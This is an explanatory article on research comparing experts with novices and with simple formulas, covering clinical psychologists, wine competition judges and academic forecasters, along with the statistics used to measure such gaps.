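# Professions where experts barely outperform novices

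## What it means to say that experts barely outperform novices

In some professions, years of experience and a high reputation add little to the accuracy of a practitioner's judgments. Students and recent graduates do about as well as their seniors, and a simple formula sometimes does better than both. Researchers have reported such findings for clinical psychologists, political forecasters and stock pickers, and have studied whether the same is true of wine judges, psychotherapists and physicians. In an early account for business readers, *How Expert Are the Experts?*, Armstrong (1981) argued that expertise beyond a minimal level, which an introductory course can supply, does little for the accuracy of a forecast, and advised anyone who must hire an expert forecaster to hire the cheapest.

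Researchers make this claim about only some kinds of skilled work. Chess masters beat beginners, and *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) counts weather forecasters and experienced bridge players among the people whose judgments deserve trust. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traces much of the disagreement among researchers to the fields they chose to study. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied fields with stable objects, such as physics.

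Larrick and Feiler define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. By that definition, someone who does no better than a novice is not an expert. The claim that experts barely outperform novices only makes sense if "expert" means a person with recognised credentials, years of work or a reputation, whatever their results. A trained novice is a student or recent graduate of the same profession, while a layperson has no training in it.

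### Four different comparisons

Armstrong supported the claim with studies that compared quite different things. The economist Alfred Cowles compared the advice of 16 financial services with the market average for 1928 to 1932 and found the advice slightly worse. In another study, people read reports of strangers' personality traits and predicted which of the strangers had homosexual tendencies. Students who had just read a paper on the subject did better than psychologists with many years of experience. In a third, sportswriters forecast football scores a little more accurately than graduate students and faculty members. A profession could easily produce one of these results and not the others.

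It helps to distinguish four comparisons. Comparing experts with laypeople shows whether experts know anything that outsiders do not. Comparing experienced practitioners with trained novices shows whether years of work add anything to training. Comparing the best practitioners with average ones shows whether it matters whom a client hires. The fourth comparison is between experts and a simple benchmark, such as chance, the base rate (how often the event happens in general), a formula or a market index.

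DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, made all four on a single task. They had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The task had 18 versions, each with a different way of motivating the workers, such as a payment per 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then told forecasters the average score in three versions and asked them to predict it in the other 15. The actual average across those 15 was 1,941 points.

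| Forecasters | Number | Average error (points) | Average rank correlation with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 0.42 |
| PhD students in economics | 147 | 171 | 0.48 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 |
| Random guess between 1,500 and 2,200 | – | 225 | 0 |
| Mean of the 208 academics' forecasts | – | 93 | 0.83 |

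The academics clearly beat the online workers, who were laypeople, but did not beat the PhD students. Full professors had, if anything, slightly larger errors than assistant professors, and academics with many citations had larger errors than those with few. DellaVigna and Pope tried to pick out the most accurate fifth of the academics in advance, using rank, field, effort, confidence and accuracy on one of the forecasts, but the fifth they chose did no better than the whole group. The typical academic beat a random guess within a plausible range but did much worse than the mean of all the academics' forecasts, which was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

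A test also needs a criterion, the outcome against which judgments are scored. Here it was the workers' actual performance. Even with the same criterion, the scoring method can determine the result. The academics' lead over the online workers disappears in the last column of the table, which scores only whether a forecaster put the 15 versions in the right order, not the size of the errors. The online workers underestimated effort across the versions but ranked them just as well. Asking an academic instead would therefore be of considerable help to a manager who needs to budget for a given output, but not to one who only wants to know which inducement works best.

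A profession can pass one comparison and fail another for several reasons. Sometimes training already conveys most of what anyone can learn. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes a 1989 review by Garb of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, which found that training improved accuracy significantly but experience after training hardly improved it. Competition can be another reason. Larrick and Feiler point out that scouts for American football teams judge college players far better than novices could, but every team pays for good scouting, so no team reliably beats the others. Stock analysts can value a company sensibly, but the share price already reflects other analysts' valuations, which leaves little to predict about its next move.

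### The experience effect and the spread between practitioners

The experience effect is how much a practitioner's performance changes with more years or cases. The spread between practitioners is how much they differ in true skill, whatever the cause. The spread can be large even when the experience effect is flat, though readers often assume otherwise. Suppose a hundred therapists have patient recovery rates between 40% and 70%, and each therapist's rate stays the same from the first year to the last. The experience effect is zero, but a patient would still benefit from knowing each therapist's rate and couldn't infer it from years in practice.

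The online workers in DellaVigna and Pope's study come close to this pattern. Some of them had done the key-pressing task before they forecast, and this did not noticeably improve their accuracy, though the task gave them only ten minutes of experience, far less than a career would. The workers also differed widely, and the fifth of them that DellaVigna and Pope selected for confidence, effort and accuracy on one forecast nearly matched the academics.

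### Measures of a gap

The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical distance of a member from their group's average). *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found d = 0.12 in favour of the more experienced clinicians. It counted both education and clinical practice as experience, so its figure mixes two of the four comparisons.

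A d is easier to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen expert beats a randomly chosen novice. If skill follows a bell curve in both groups, with equal standard deviations, then the difference between a random expert and a random novice, measured in those standard deviations, has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the expert does better is therefore Φ(d/√2), the formula in easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This chance is about 53% for d = 0.12 and about 76% for d = 1. For the heights of young American adults, d is about 2, and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time (Wuensch, 2015, *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*). In DellaVigna and Pope's data, d works out at roughly 0.03 between academics and PhD students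 and 0.9 between academics and online workers.

Small differences are also hard to detect. A researcher needs about 1,100 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of finding a true d of 0.12. Bolger notes that many studies of experts have used very small samples. A report of "no significant difference" from a few dozen practitioners is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

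Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square, the share of variance explained, is how much of the variation in one quantity a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The mean forecast of DellaVigna and Pope's academics correlated 0.77 with the results, explaining 59% of the variance. The average correlation for a single academic was 0.45, or about 20% of the variance. A d of 0.12 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of 0.06, which explains less than half of one per cent of the variance. A useful relation can look negligible when expressed as a share of variance. In the old data that Wuensch cites, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.40, which explains only 16% of the variance, yet the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

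Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if the measurement were repeated. It can be estimated by measuring the same people twice and correlating their scores. Among DellaVigna and Pope's academics, the size of a person's error on one version of the task correlated only 0.09 with the size of their error on another, compared with 0.29 among the less expert forecasters. A single forecast is therefore a very poor measure of an academic's skill. Fifteen forecasts together would have a reliability of about 0.6, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. The low reliability of a single forecast may partly explain the failure to find a superior fifth among the academics, since one forecast was the only track record available for choosing them.

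### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often state a probability rather than a yes or no. The Brier score for one such forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A set of forecasts is scored by the average, and lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, the baseline in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores on the ForecastBench question set of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

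A low score alone does not prove skill. If an event happens one time in ten, a person who says 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares every score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. That baseline score was 0.216 on about 1,500 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly, because some sets are easier.

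Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Larrick and Feiler report that when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in general are right only about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Calibration is not enough either, because a forecaster who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated when the base rate is 10%, without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. Li and colleagues use a standard breakdown of the Brier score, in which the score equals the calibration error, minus the forecaster's success in making that distinction (resolution), plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. With a base rate of 10%, this last term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so their score is also 0.09.

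### The ceiling and the headroom

Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy that any person or method can achieve with the available information. For tosses of a fair coin, the ceiling is 50%, and practice can't raise it. In most professions, the ceiling is higher than for a coin toss but lower than for tomorrow's weather.

Suppose each event on a list has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A forecaster who always says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and nobody can do better in the long run. Someone who always says 50% will average 0.25. That is only 0.04 worse than perfect use of the information, so an expert has little room to outperform a sensible novice. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, so it also limits how far a machine could surpass the best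 person. If the best human forecaster averages 0.22 on this list, the headroom is 0.01.

In real professions, the ceiling on accuracy is hard to locate. Formulas usually beat clinicians by only a little, and Bolger infers from this that the ceiling in clinical diagnosis is low. That is reasonable, but the accuracy of the best predictor tried so far is only a lower bound on the ceiling. A better test or a new kind of record could raise the ceiling by supplying information that neither the clinician nor the formula had.

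A careful tester first decides whom to compare and on what criterion, then checks whether practitioners agree with themselves when they judge the same case twice. Next, the tester compares practitioners with a formula or other benchmark and checks whether good records last longer than luck would explain. To measure the effect of experience, the tester follows the same practitioners for years, separates experience from age and date of training, and corrects for measurement errors that could hide real skill. The tester should do all this before asking how much better the best practitioners are than beginners, or why practitioners haven't learned from experience, which usually means looking at the feedback they get.

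## Choosing whom to compare: clinical psychologists, students and secretaries

In the 1950s, psychologists in American hospitals often looked for brain damage with the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies nine geometric figures and the psychologist looks for distortions in the copies. Goldberg (1959), in *The Effectiveness of Clinicians' Judgments*, tested their accuracy. He collected the drawings of 30 patients, half with brain damage and half with psychiatric disorders but no brain damage. Four staff psychologists, ten psychology trainees and eight hospital secretaries with no training in psychology judged each patient from the drawings alone. Goldberg also gave the drawings to one of the country's leading authorities on the test.

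| Judges | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff psychologists | 4 | 65% |
| Psychology trainees | 10 | 70% |
| Secretaries | 8 | 67% |
| Leading authority on the test | 1 | 83% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

The staff psychologists had a useful skill compared with guessing, but they showed no benefit from training and practice together when compared with the secretaries, or from practice alone when compared with the trainees. The authority's score suggests that the drawings contained information the staff psychologists missed, so their 65% was probably well below the highest accuracy the drawings allowed.

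But four psychologists judging 30 patients made only 120 diagnoses, and the secretaries made 240, so the 2-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The psychologists may have been slightly better than the secretaries, but a large advantage is unlikely. The authority's 83% was 25 patients out of 30. Someone with the 68% accuracy of Goldberg's average judge would do that well about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

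Research on another drawing test may help explain why the secretaries did about as well as the psychologists. *The Clinician as Subject* (Ruscio, 2006) describes experiments by Chapman and Chapman in the 1960s on drawings of human figures. Clinical psychologists and laypeople shared many false beliefs about what such drawings reveal, such as that suspicious people draw large eyes. The Chapmans then showed people drawings in which the suspicious patients were less likely to have drawn large eyes, and people still reported that suspicion and large eyes went together. If psychologists interpret drawings partly through associations that laypeople share, a secretary can interpret them about as well.

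Goldberg's result depends partly on his choice of test. Wood, Garb and colleagues report in *Clinical Assessment* (2002) that psychologists judge patients more accurately when they have results from the MMPI, a long questionnaire with numerical scales, but not when they have responses to the Rorschach inkblots. A layperson can't do much with a page of MMPI scores, so a comparison based on that test is more likely to show a benefit from training.

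### More information, more confidence

Goldberg's judges saw only a few drawings, whereas a psychologist in practice usually has a case history as well. An expert might need that much material to outperform a beginner. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) tested how judgments change as judges read more about a case. His 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read the published case of a young man, Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about his personality and behaviour and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

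| Stage | New material | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed since the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few facts, such as his age, job and military service | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| 2 | Childhood to age 12 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| 3 | High school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| 4 | Army service and life afterwards | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 answers right but had seven, two more than guessing would produce. Accuracy did not rise significantly between the first stage and the last, while confidence rose by almost 20 points. All but two of the judges finished overconfident. They changed about half of their answers after reading about Kidd's childhood, but the new answers were no better than the old ones.

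The psychologists were no more accurate than the students, but this is weak evidence about expertise. There were only eight psychologists, and the questions were so hard that everyone scored close to chance, which would make any two groups look alike. The result for confidence is more informative because confidence had plenty of room to rise, and it rose without any gain in accuracy to justify it. However, this result comes from a single patient, and the extra pages might have helped with a patient whose later life explained more about him.

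*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence. More confident judgments were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was about 0.15, which explains only about 2% of the variance in accuracy. The link was weakest in studies that asked for repeated judgments, as Oskamp's did. Experience doesn't necessarily make clinicians more confident. In Goldberg's study, and in an earlier one by Oskamp, the experienced psychologists were less sure of their diagnoses than the less experienced judges.

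Clinicians can also be too optimistic about their own patients. *Clinicians' prediction and recall of therapeutic interventions* (Castonguay, Janis and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 study by Hannan and others in which 40 trainees and licensed therapists predicted which of 550 patients would be worse off at the end of treatment. They predicted this for only three patients. Forty got worse, including one of the three. The therapists' predictions were wrong for 41 patients, one more than if they had predicted that nobody would get worse.

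### Training and years in practice

Goldberg's trainees were already partway through their professional education, so comparing them with the staff reveals little about the value of training. Howard Garb, a clinical psychologist who has reviewed this research several times, separated the effects of training from those of experience. His 1989 review, described in the previous section, found that training helped but later experience hardly did. He also noted that in some studies, experienced judges were better at knowing which of their judgments were likely to be right, even though they weren't right more often overall.

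In *Studying the Clinician* (1998), Garb cited a rare study that followed the same students through their training. Aronson and Akamatsu (1981) had graduate students describe psychiatric patients from their MMPI results, and compared the descriptions with interviews of the patients and their families. The correlation between the descriptions and the interviews was about 0.2 before the students took a course on the test and a little over 0.4 afterward. It barely changed after a further year of supervised practice with patients. The study was small, but it followed the same people, so differences between groups of judges can't explain the result.

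Camerer and Johnson similarly concluded in a 1991 review, as outlined by CogSci Summaries, that professionals and graduate students outperform novices at some kinds of clinical assessment but do not outperform each other. Wilcox, Schroeder and Drefs (2023), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describe studies of school psychologists, who assess children for learning disabilities and other problems. Among people already in the profession, neither further education nor experience was generally related to diagnostic accuracy. Practitioners did reach an accurate diagnosis faster than students and considered fewer hypotheses. That speed helps a clinic with a waiting list, but it would not show up in a study that scores only accuracy. Wilcox and colleagues also note that practitioners often make more errors than students when giving standardised tests, perhaps because the students learned the rules more recently.

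An average can also hide large differences among experienced therapists. In *Expertise in Clinical Psychology* (2013), advanced university students, trainee therapists and experienced psychotherapists worked on a complex written case of a patient with depression, borderline personality disorder and an addiction. The students recognised the depression but did not adequately address the other problems. The trainees did best. Some of the experienced therapists handled the case almost perfectly, while others got the diagnosis wrong or planned a treatment that did not fit the patient.

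### A small effect or none

The meta-analysis by Spengler and colleagues gives the most careful estimate of the overall gap, d = 0.12 in favour of clinicians with more education or practice. They call the effect small but reliable and say that it amounts to almost a 13% increase in accuracy. That percentage appears to come from a common way of presenting correlations, in which a correlation of 0.06 becomes a success rate of 53% for one group and 47% for the other. The 6-point difference is 13% of 47. These rates illustrate the size of the correlation and are not measurements of how often clinicians were right.

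When people with 68% accuracy each judge 30 patients, as in Goldberg's task, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points. A d of 0.12 is then a difference of about one point, so the more experienced clinicians would make about one extra correct diagnosis in every hundred.

A follow-up, *A comprehensive meta-reanalysis of the robustness of the experience-accuracy effect* (2015), extended the analysis from studies published up to 1996 to those published up to 2010. The newer studies covered 6,685 clinicians and gave d = 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). This is almost the same result as the older studies gave with different clinicians and partly different training programmes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even at the top of the interval, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than one with less only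 57% of the time.

Psychologists have interpreted these numbers differently. *Clinical Judgment Accuracy* (2009), Ridley and Shaw-Ridley's reply to the first meta-analysis, called the marginal improvement disconcerting and a wake-up call for the profession. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, answering critics of their 2014 review, wrote in the *Psychotherapy Bulletin* that they had found no support for the belief that experience improves clinical decision-making. Castonguay and colleagues cite the 2009 meta-analysis as showing that training and experience had no effect on the validity of clinicians' judgments, although it reported a positive one.

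Reviewers disagree partly because they combine studies differently. The studies in the first meta-analysis averaged about 61 clinicians each, far too few to detect so small a difference reliably. A reviewer who goes through such studies one by one will find that almost none of them detected an effect, and can easily conclude that none exists. Pooling the data makes a small effect detectable, so Spengler and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of whether there is any effect.

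It is harder to say what the effect measures. Because it combines education with practice, some or all of it could come from training, as Garb's reviews would suggest. If so, the benefit of years in practice alone would be smaller than 0.12 and might be zero. But many of the studies compared people with similar experience, such as students at different stages of the same programme, and a narrow range of experience tends to produce a small difference. One of the largest effects in the first meta-analysis, d = 1.71, came from a 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer that compared people with a great deal of clinical experience to people with none. At that size, the experienced person does better 89% of the time. This is only one study, chosen here for its extreme result, but it shows how much larger the effect can be when the comparison group is outsiders rather than junior colleagues.

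Defenders of experience can also object that most of these studies give every judge the same written information. In a clinic, psychologists have to decide what to ask, notice what the patient avoids and choose which tests to give. Experience might improve those skills without improving how well psychologists interpret a prepared file. Wilcox and colleagues make the related complaint that a score for diagnostic accuracy leaves out the questions a psychologist chose to pursue and the reasoning that led to the answer.

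The objection is fair, but evidence from ordinary practice gives it little support. Wood and colleagues compared the diagnoses that mental health professionals make in their daily work with diagnoses from structured interviews, which follow a fixed set of questions. In the studies they cite, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians who chose their own questions often missed disorders that were found in structured interviews, including personality disorders and substance abuse. These studies did not separate senior clinicians from junior ones, so they can't rule out that experience improves interviewing. They do show that the freedom to choose questions, supposedly the experienced clinician's advantage, often leads to a worse diagnosis than a standard list of questions.

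## Checking whether experts agree with themselves: wine judges

Goldberg could mark each diagnosis right or wrong because he knew which of his 30 patients had brain damage, but nobody has a comparable answer key for the quality of a wine. A researcher can still pour a judge the same wine twice, without saying so, and compare the scores. If the judge gives it 86 points and then 94, the scores are off by at least four points on average, whatever the right score is. It makes sense to test consistency before accuracy because the test needs no answer key, and a judge who fails it can't be accurate.

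If a judge's errors are random, the judge's scores can't correlate with any criterion more strongly than the square root of the scores' reliability. If the reliability is 0.25, the correlation can be at most 0.5, so the scores would explain no more than a quarter of the variance in quality, even if the judge's taste were otherwise perfect.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call consistency a "silver standard" for when there is no known outcome to serve as the gold standard. They describe a 1998 test in which 27 general practitioners read 45 cases and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

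### The same bottle, three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in northern California. He became curious about competitions when his wines won medals at some and nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. The California State Fair let him test its judges from 2005 to 2008, between 65 and 70 of them each year. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, and three of the glasses came from the same bottle, though the judges did not know which three (Hodgson, 2008, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*).

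About 10% of the judges scored the identical glasses within a single medal band. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, perhaps because a fault such as a smell of vinegar is easier to recognise than excellence. Scores typically varied by four points either way on a scale from 80 to 100, according to a press account reposted in Meyer's *Fun With Statistics*.

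The judges who were most consistent in one year were about average in other years, so the fair could not have solved its problem by inviting back only those judges. Hodgson took this to mean that their good year had been luck. It could also be that a few repeated glasses a year are too few to identify the steadier judges, just as a single forecast was too little to identify the best of DellaVigna and Pope's academics.

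In a later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested that a judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 to count as an expert. Weighted kappa is a version of the kappa scale that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7, both at the State Fair and in a separate study by Gawel and Godden. Hodgson chose the threshold himself, and a lower one would pass more judges.

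Hodgson tested judges under the conditions in which competitions award their medals. Tasting wines in flights of 30 may make judges less consistent, because the palate tires and a delicate wine may follow a heavy one. A critic who spends an evening with one bottle might be steadier. The wines must also be served blind, because expectations alter taste. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* compares this effect to people preferring Pepsi in blind tests and Coke when they can see the label.

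### The same wine in 13 competitions

Hodgson (2009) next compared the results of 13 American competitions that judged more than 4,000 wines in 2003. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won a gold medal in at least one, but 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other.

A wine with many entries has many chances both to win and to fail, so this alone doesn't prove that medals are random. Hodgson calculated what pure chance would produce. Beervana (2009), a beer blog, quotes the calculation for the 375 wines that entered exactly five competitions. If every wine had a 9% chance of gold each time, the number with no golds should be 375 × 0.91⁵, or 234. The same method gives 116 wines with one gold, 23 with two and 2 with three. The actual numbers were very close.

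If some wines were better and the judges could tell, golds would be concentrated among those wines. The next table shows how large that effect would have to be to become visible. The first column of numbers is Hodgson's chance calculation. The other two show the results if a fifth of the wines are superior and either twice or five times as likely as the rest to win gold, with the average chance kept at 9%.

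| Golds in five competitions | All wines equal | Superior wines twice as likely to win | Superior wines five times as likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 236 | 250 |
| One | 116 | 112 | 91 |
| Two | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Three or more | 2 | 3 | 8 |

A fivefold advantage would have stood out, mostly in the number of wines with three or more golds, but a twofold advantage would have been almost invisible in 375 wines. Hodgson's data support his conclusion that chance greatly influences which wines win gold, though not the stronger claim that gold medals carry no information about quality.

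A winery can improve its chance of winning a gold medal by entering more competitions. With a 9% chance of gold at each competition, an ordinary wine has a 38% chance of winning at least one in five attempts and a 71% chance in 13. The Los Angeles County Fair charged $75 to enter a wine in the year the study came out.

The chairman of that fair's contest, Robert Small, told the Los Angeles Times that the idea of everything being chance was "hogwash", and pointed out that his judges were winemakers and others with proven skill. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger and certified wine educator, made the better argument that some competitions are better run than others, and that a meaningful medal from a good one will look random when pooled with medals from the rest. His logic is right, because if one competition judged perfectly and the other 12 awarded medals at random, its golds would be statistically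 independent of theirs. But Roberts also conceded that consumers can't tell which competition is the good one.

Random judging is only one of several possible causes of disagreement between competitions. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, separate the risk due to which jury a wine gets within a competition from the risk due to different standards across competitions. Hodgson acknowledged that wineries might send different samples to different events. The State Fair study is stronger evidence about the judges because the same person tasted wine from the same bottle more than once on the same occasion.

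### An index of consistency and discrimination

A judge who gives every wine a bronze would pass Hodgson's first test, because the scores always stay within one medal band. Those scores are consistent but useless, so a good test also has to measure discrimination, which is whether the judge gives different scores to different wines.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two by dividing discrimination by inconsistency. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate discrimination as the mean square between items, which measures how far apart a judge's average scores for different items are. Inconsistency is the mean square within repetitions, which measures how far apart the judge's scores for the same item are. Suppose two judges each taste four wines twice:

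| Wine | Judge A's two scores | Judge B's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82, 84 | 80, 88 |
| 2 | 87, 89 | 93, 85 |
| 3 | 90, 92 | 87, 93 |
| 4 | 93, 95 | 96, 90 |

Judge A's averages for the four wines are 83, 88, 91 and 94, and the overall average is 89. The squared distances from 89 are 36, 1, 4 and 25, which add up to 66. Multiplying by two (the number of tastings) and dividing by three (the number of wines minus one) gives a discrimination of 44. Every score is one point from its wine's average, so the eight squared distances add up to 8. Dividing by four (eight scores minus four wines) gives an inconsistency of 2. Judge A's CWS is 44/2 = 22.

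Judge B's averages are 84, 89, 90 and 93, which put the wines in the same order. Discrimination is 28, but inconsistency is 25, so the CWS is only 1.12. A judge who scored at random would get about 1 in a long test, even if every score was 89, 90 or 91 and the judge looked very steady. Judge B's ranking could therefore easily be an accident.

From these figures, the estimated reliability is also about 0.91 for judge A and 0.06 for judge B. By the square-root rule, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality could be at most 0.96 for A and 0.24 for B.

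Weiss and his co-workers checked the CWS index on two tasks with known right answers. They ranked 20 students at mental arithmetic and 12 student golfers at putting, first by accuracy and then by CWS. The two rankings correlated 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. With so few people, these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the index can partly measure skill without using the right answers. *Leveraging Response Consistency within Individuals to Improve Group Accuracy for Rank-Ordering Problems* also found, in an experiment on general knowledge, that people who gave more consistent answers when asked again were more accurate.

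The index can also show a benefit from training. Weiss and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which professional ergonomists, judging patients' risk of arm and hand disorders, had higher CWS scores than both ergonomics students and members of other professions who regularly make the same judgments. In a simulation of air traffic control, CWS kept rising with practice long after the number of accidents had stopped falling. Consistency is also one reason formulas do well in hiring. Yu and Kuncel (2020) found that even randomly chosen weights, applied consistently, predicted managers' job performance better than experts did.

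### Consistent judges who disagree

A high CWS is necessary for good judgment but does not guarantee it. *Who's the Best?* (2014) compares a judge to a measuring instrument, which needs discrimination, consistency and validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy has discrimination and consistency but lacks validity. Validity is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires knowing the correct answer.

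Livestock judges, who grade farm animals by eye, can each apply a stable standard and still disagree with one another. In research by Phelps and Shanteau in the 1970s, a judge's repeated scores for the same animals correlated about 0.96, far higher than Hodgson's results for wine judges would suggest. The scores of different judges correlated only about 0.50.

That disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be as a group. If many judges correlate 0.50 with one another, their average correlation with any single criterion can't exceed the square root of 0.50, or about 0.71. Based on their self-consistency alone, the limit would have been 0.98. Some of the judges could be excellent and others poor, or all of them could be mediocre. They could also be judging different things, if one cares most about breeding and another about meat. Without a criterion, such as the later quality of the carcass,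 a researcher can't tell which of these explains the disagreement.

Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Weiss and his co-workers warn that people may agree on poor answers, as the Chapmans' clinical psychologists did when they linked suspicious patients with large eyes.

### What trained tasters do better

Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by Hodgson's results. She told the Los Angeles Times that contest judges lack the training in sensory perception they need to give repeatable evaluations. If she is right, Hodgson's results show that people with a reputation in wine judge inconsistently, but leave open how consistent they could be with proper training.

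Expert tasters have some advantages over laypeople. In experiments Gregg Solomon published in 1990, wine experts were better than novices at matching written descriptions to wines, but only when other experts had written the descriptions. This suggests that part of the skill is a shared vocabulary. Parr, Heatherbell and White compared 11 wine experts with 11 novices in 2002. The experts were better at recognising odours they had smelled earlier, but they were no more sensitive to faint odours and no better at naming what they smelled.

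A 2008 study by Goldstein and others of more than 6,000 blind tastings shows the size of the gap more clearly. When one wine cost ten times as much as another, people without wine training rated the expensive wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while people with training rated it about seven points higher. Trained tasters therefore detect something that correlates with price, and laypeople either miss it or dislike it. But price is a doubtful measure of quality, because the people who set prices and the people who train tasters belong to the same trade. The difference is also an average over many tastings, and one State Fair judge's scores for two glasses from the same bottle could differ by more than that.

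## Comparing experts with a simple formula

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical rules. Both predicted outcomes such as academic success, violence and reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Klein, reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

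*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the terms of Meehl's comparison. The professional and the rule receive the same information about each case and choose among a small number of outcomes, and the researcher scores both on their average accuracy over many cases. The information can include an interviewer's impressions, as long as someone records them in a form the rule can use. The two differ only in how they combine the information. The professional weighs it mentally, while the rule is a fixed procedure that gives the same answer whoever carries it out. Meehl did not extend the comparison to open-ended questions, for which he thought clinicians were indispensable.

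The rule can be very simple. In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime after release. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board.

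| Predictor | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score (ten or more favourable facts) | 86% | 51% |

The score did at least as well as each of the two psychiatrists in both columns, but it never beat the better one by much. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", which should have let them avoid the hardest cases, while the score gave a prediction for every man.

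### How often the formula is better

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners and estimated the average advantage of statistical methods at 13%. If they calculated that percentage the way Spengler and colleagues did for experienced clinicians, it corresponds to an effect size (d) of only about 0.12.

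The formula and the professional often tie, which average results don't show. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl accurately described the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the professional, but the two were equal in about half of the 136 studies.

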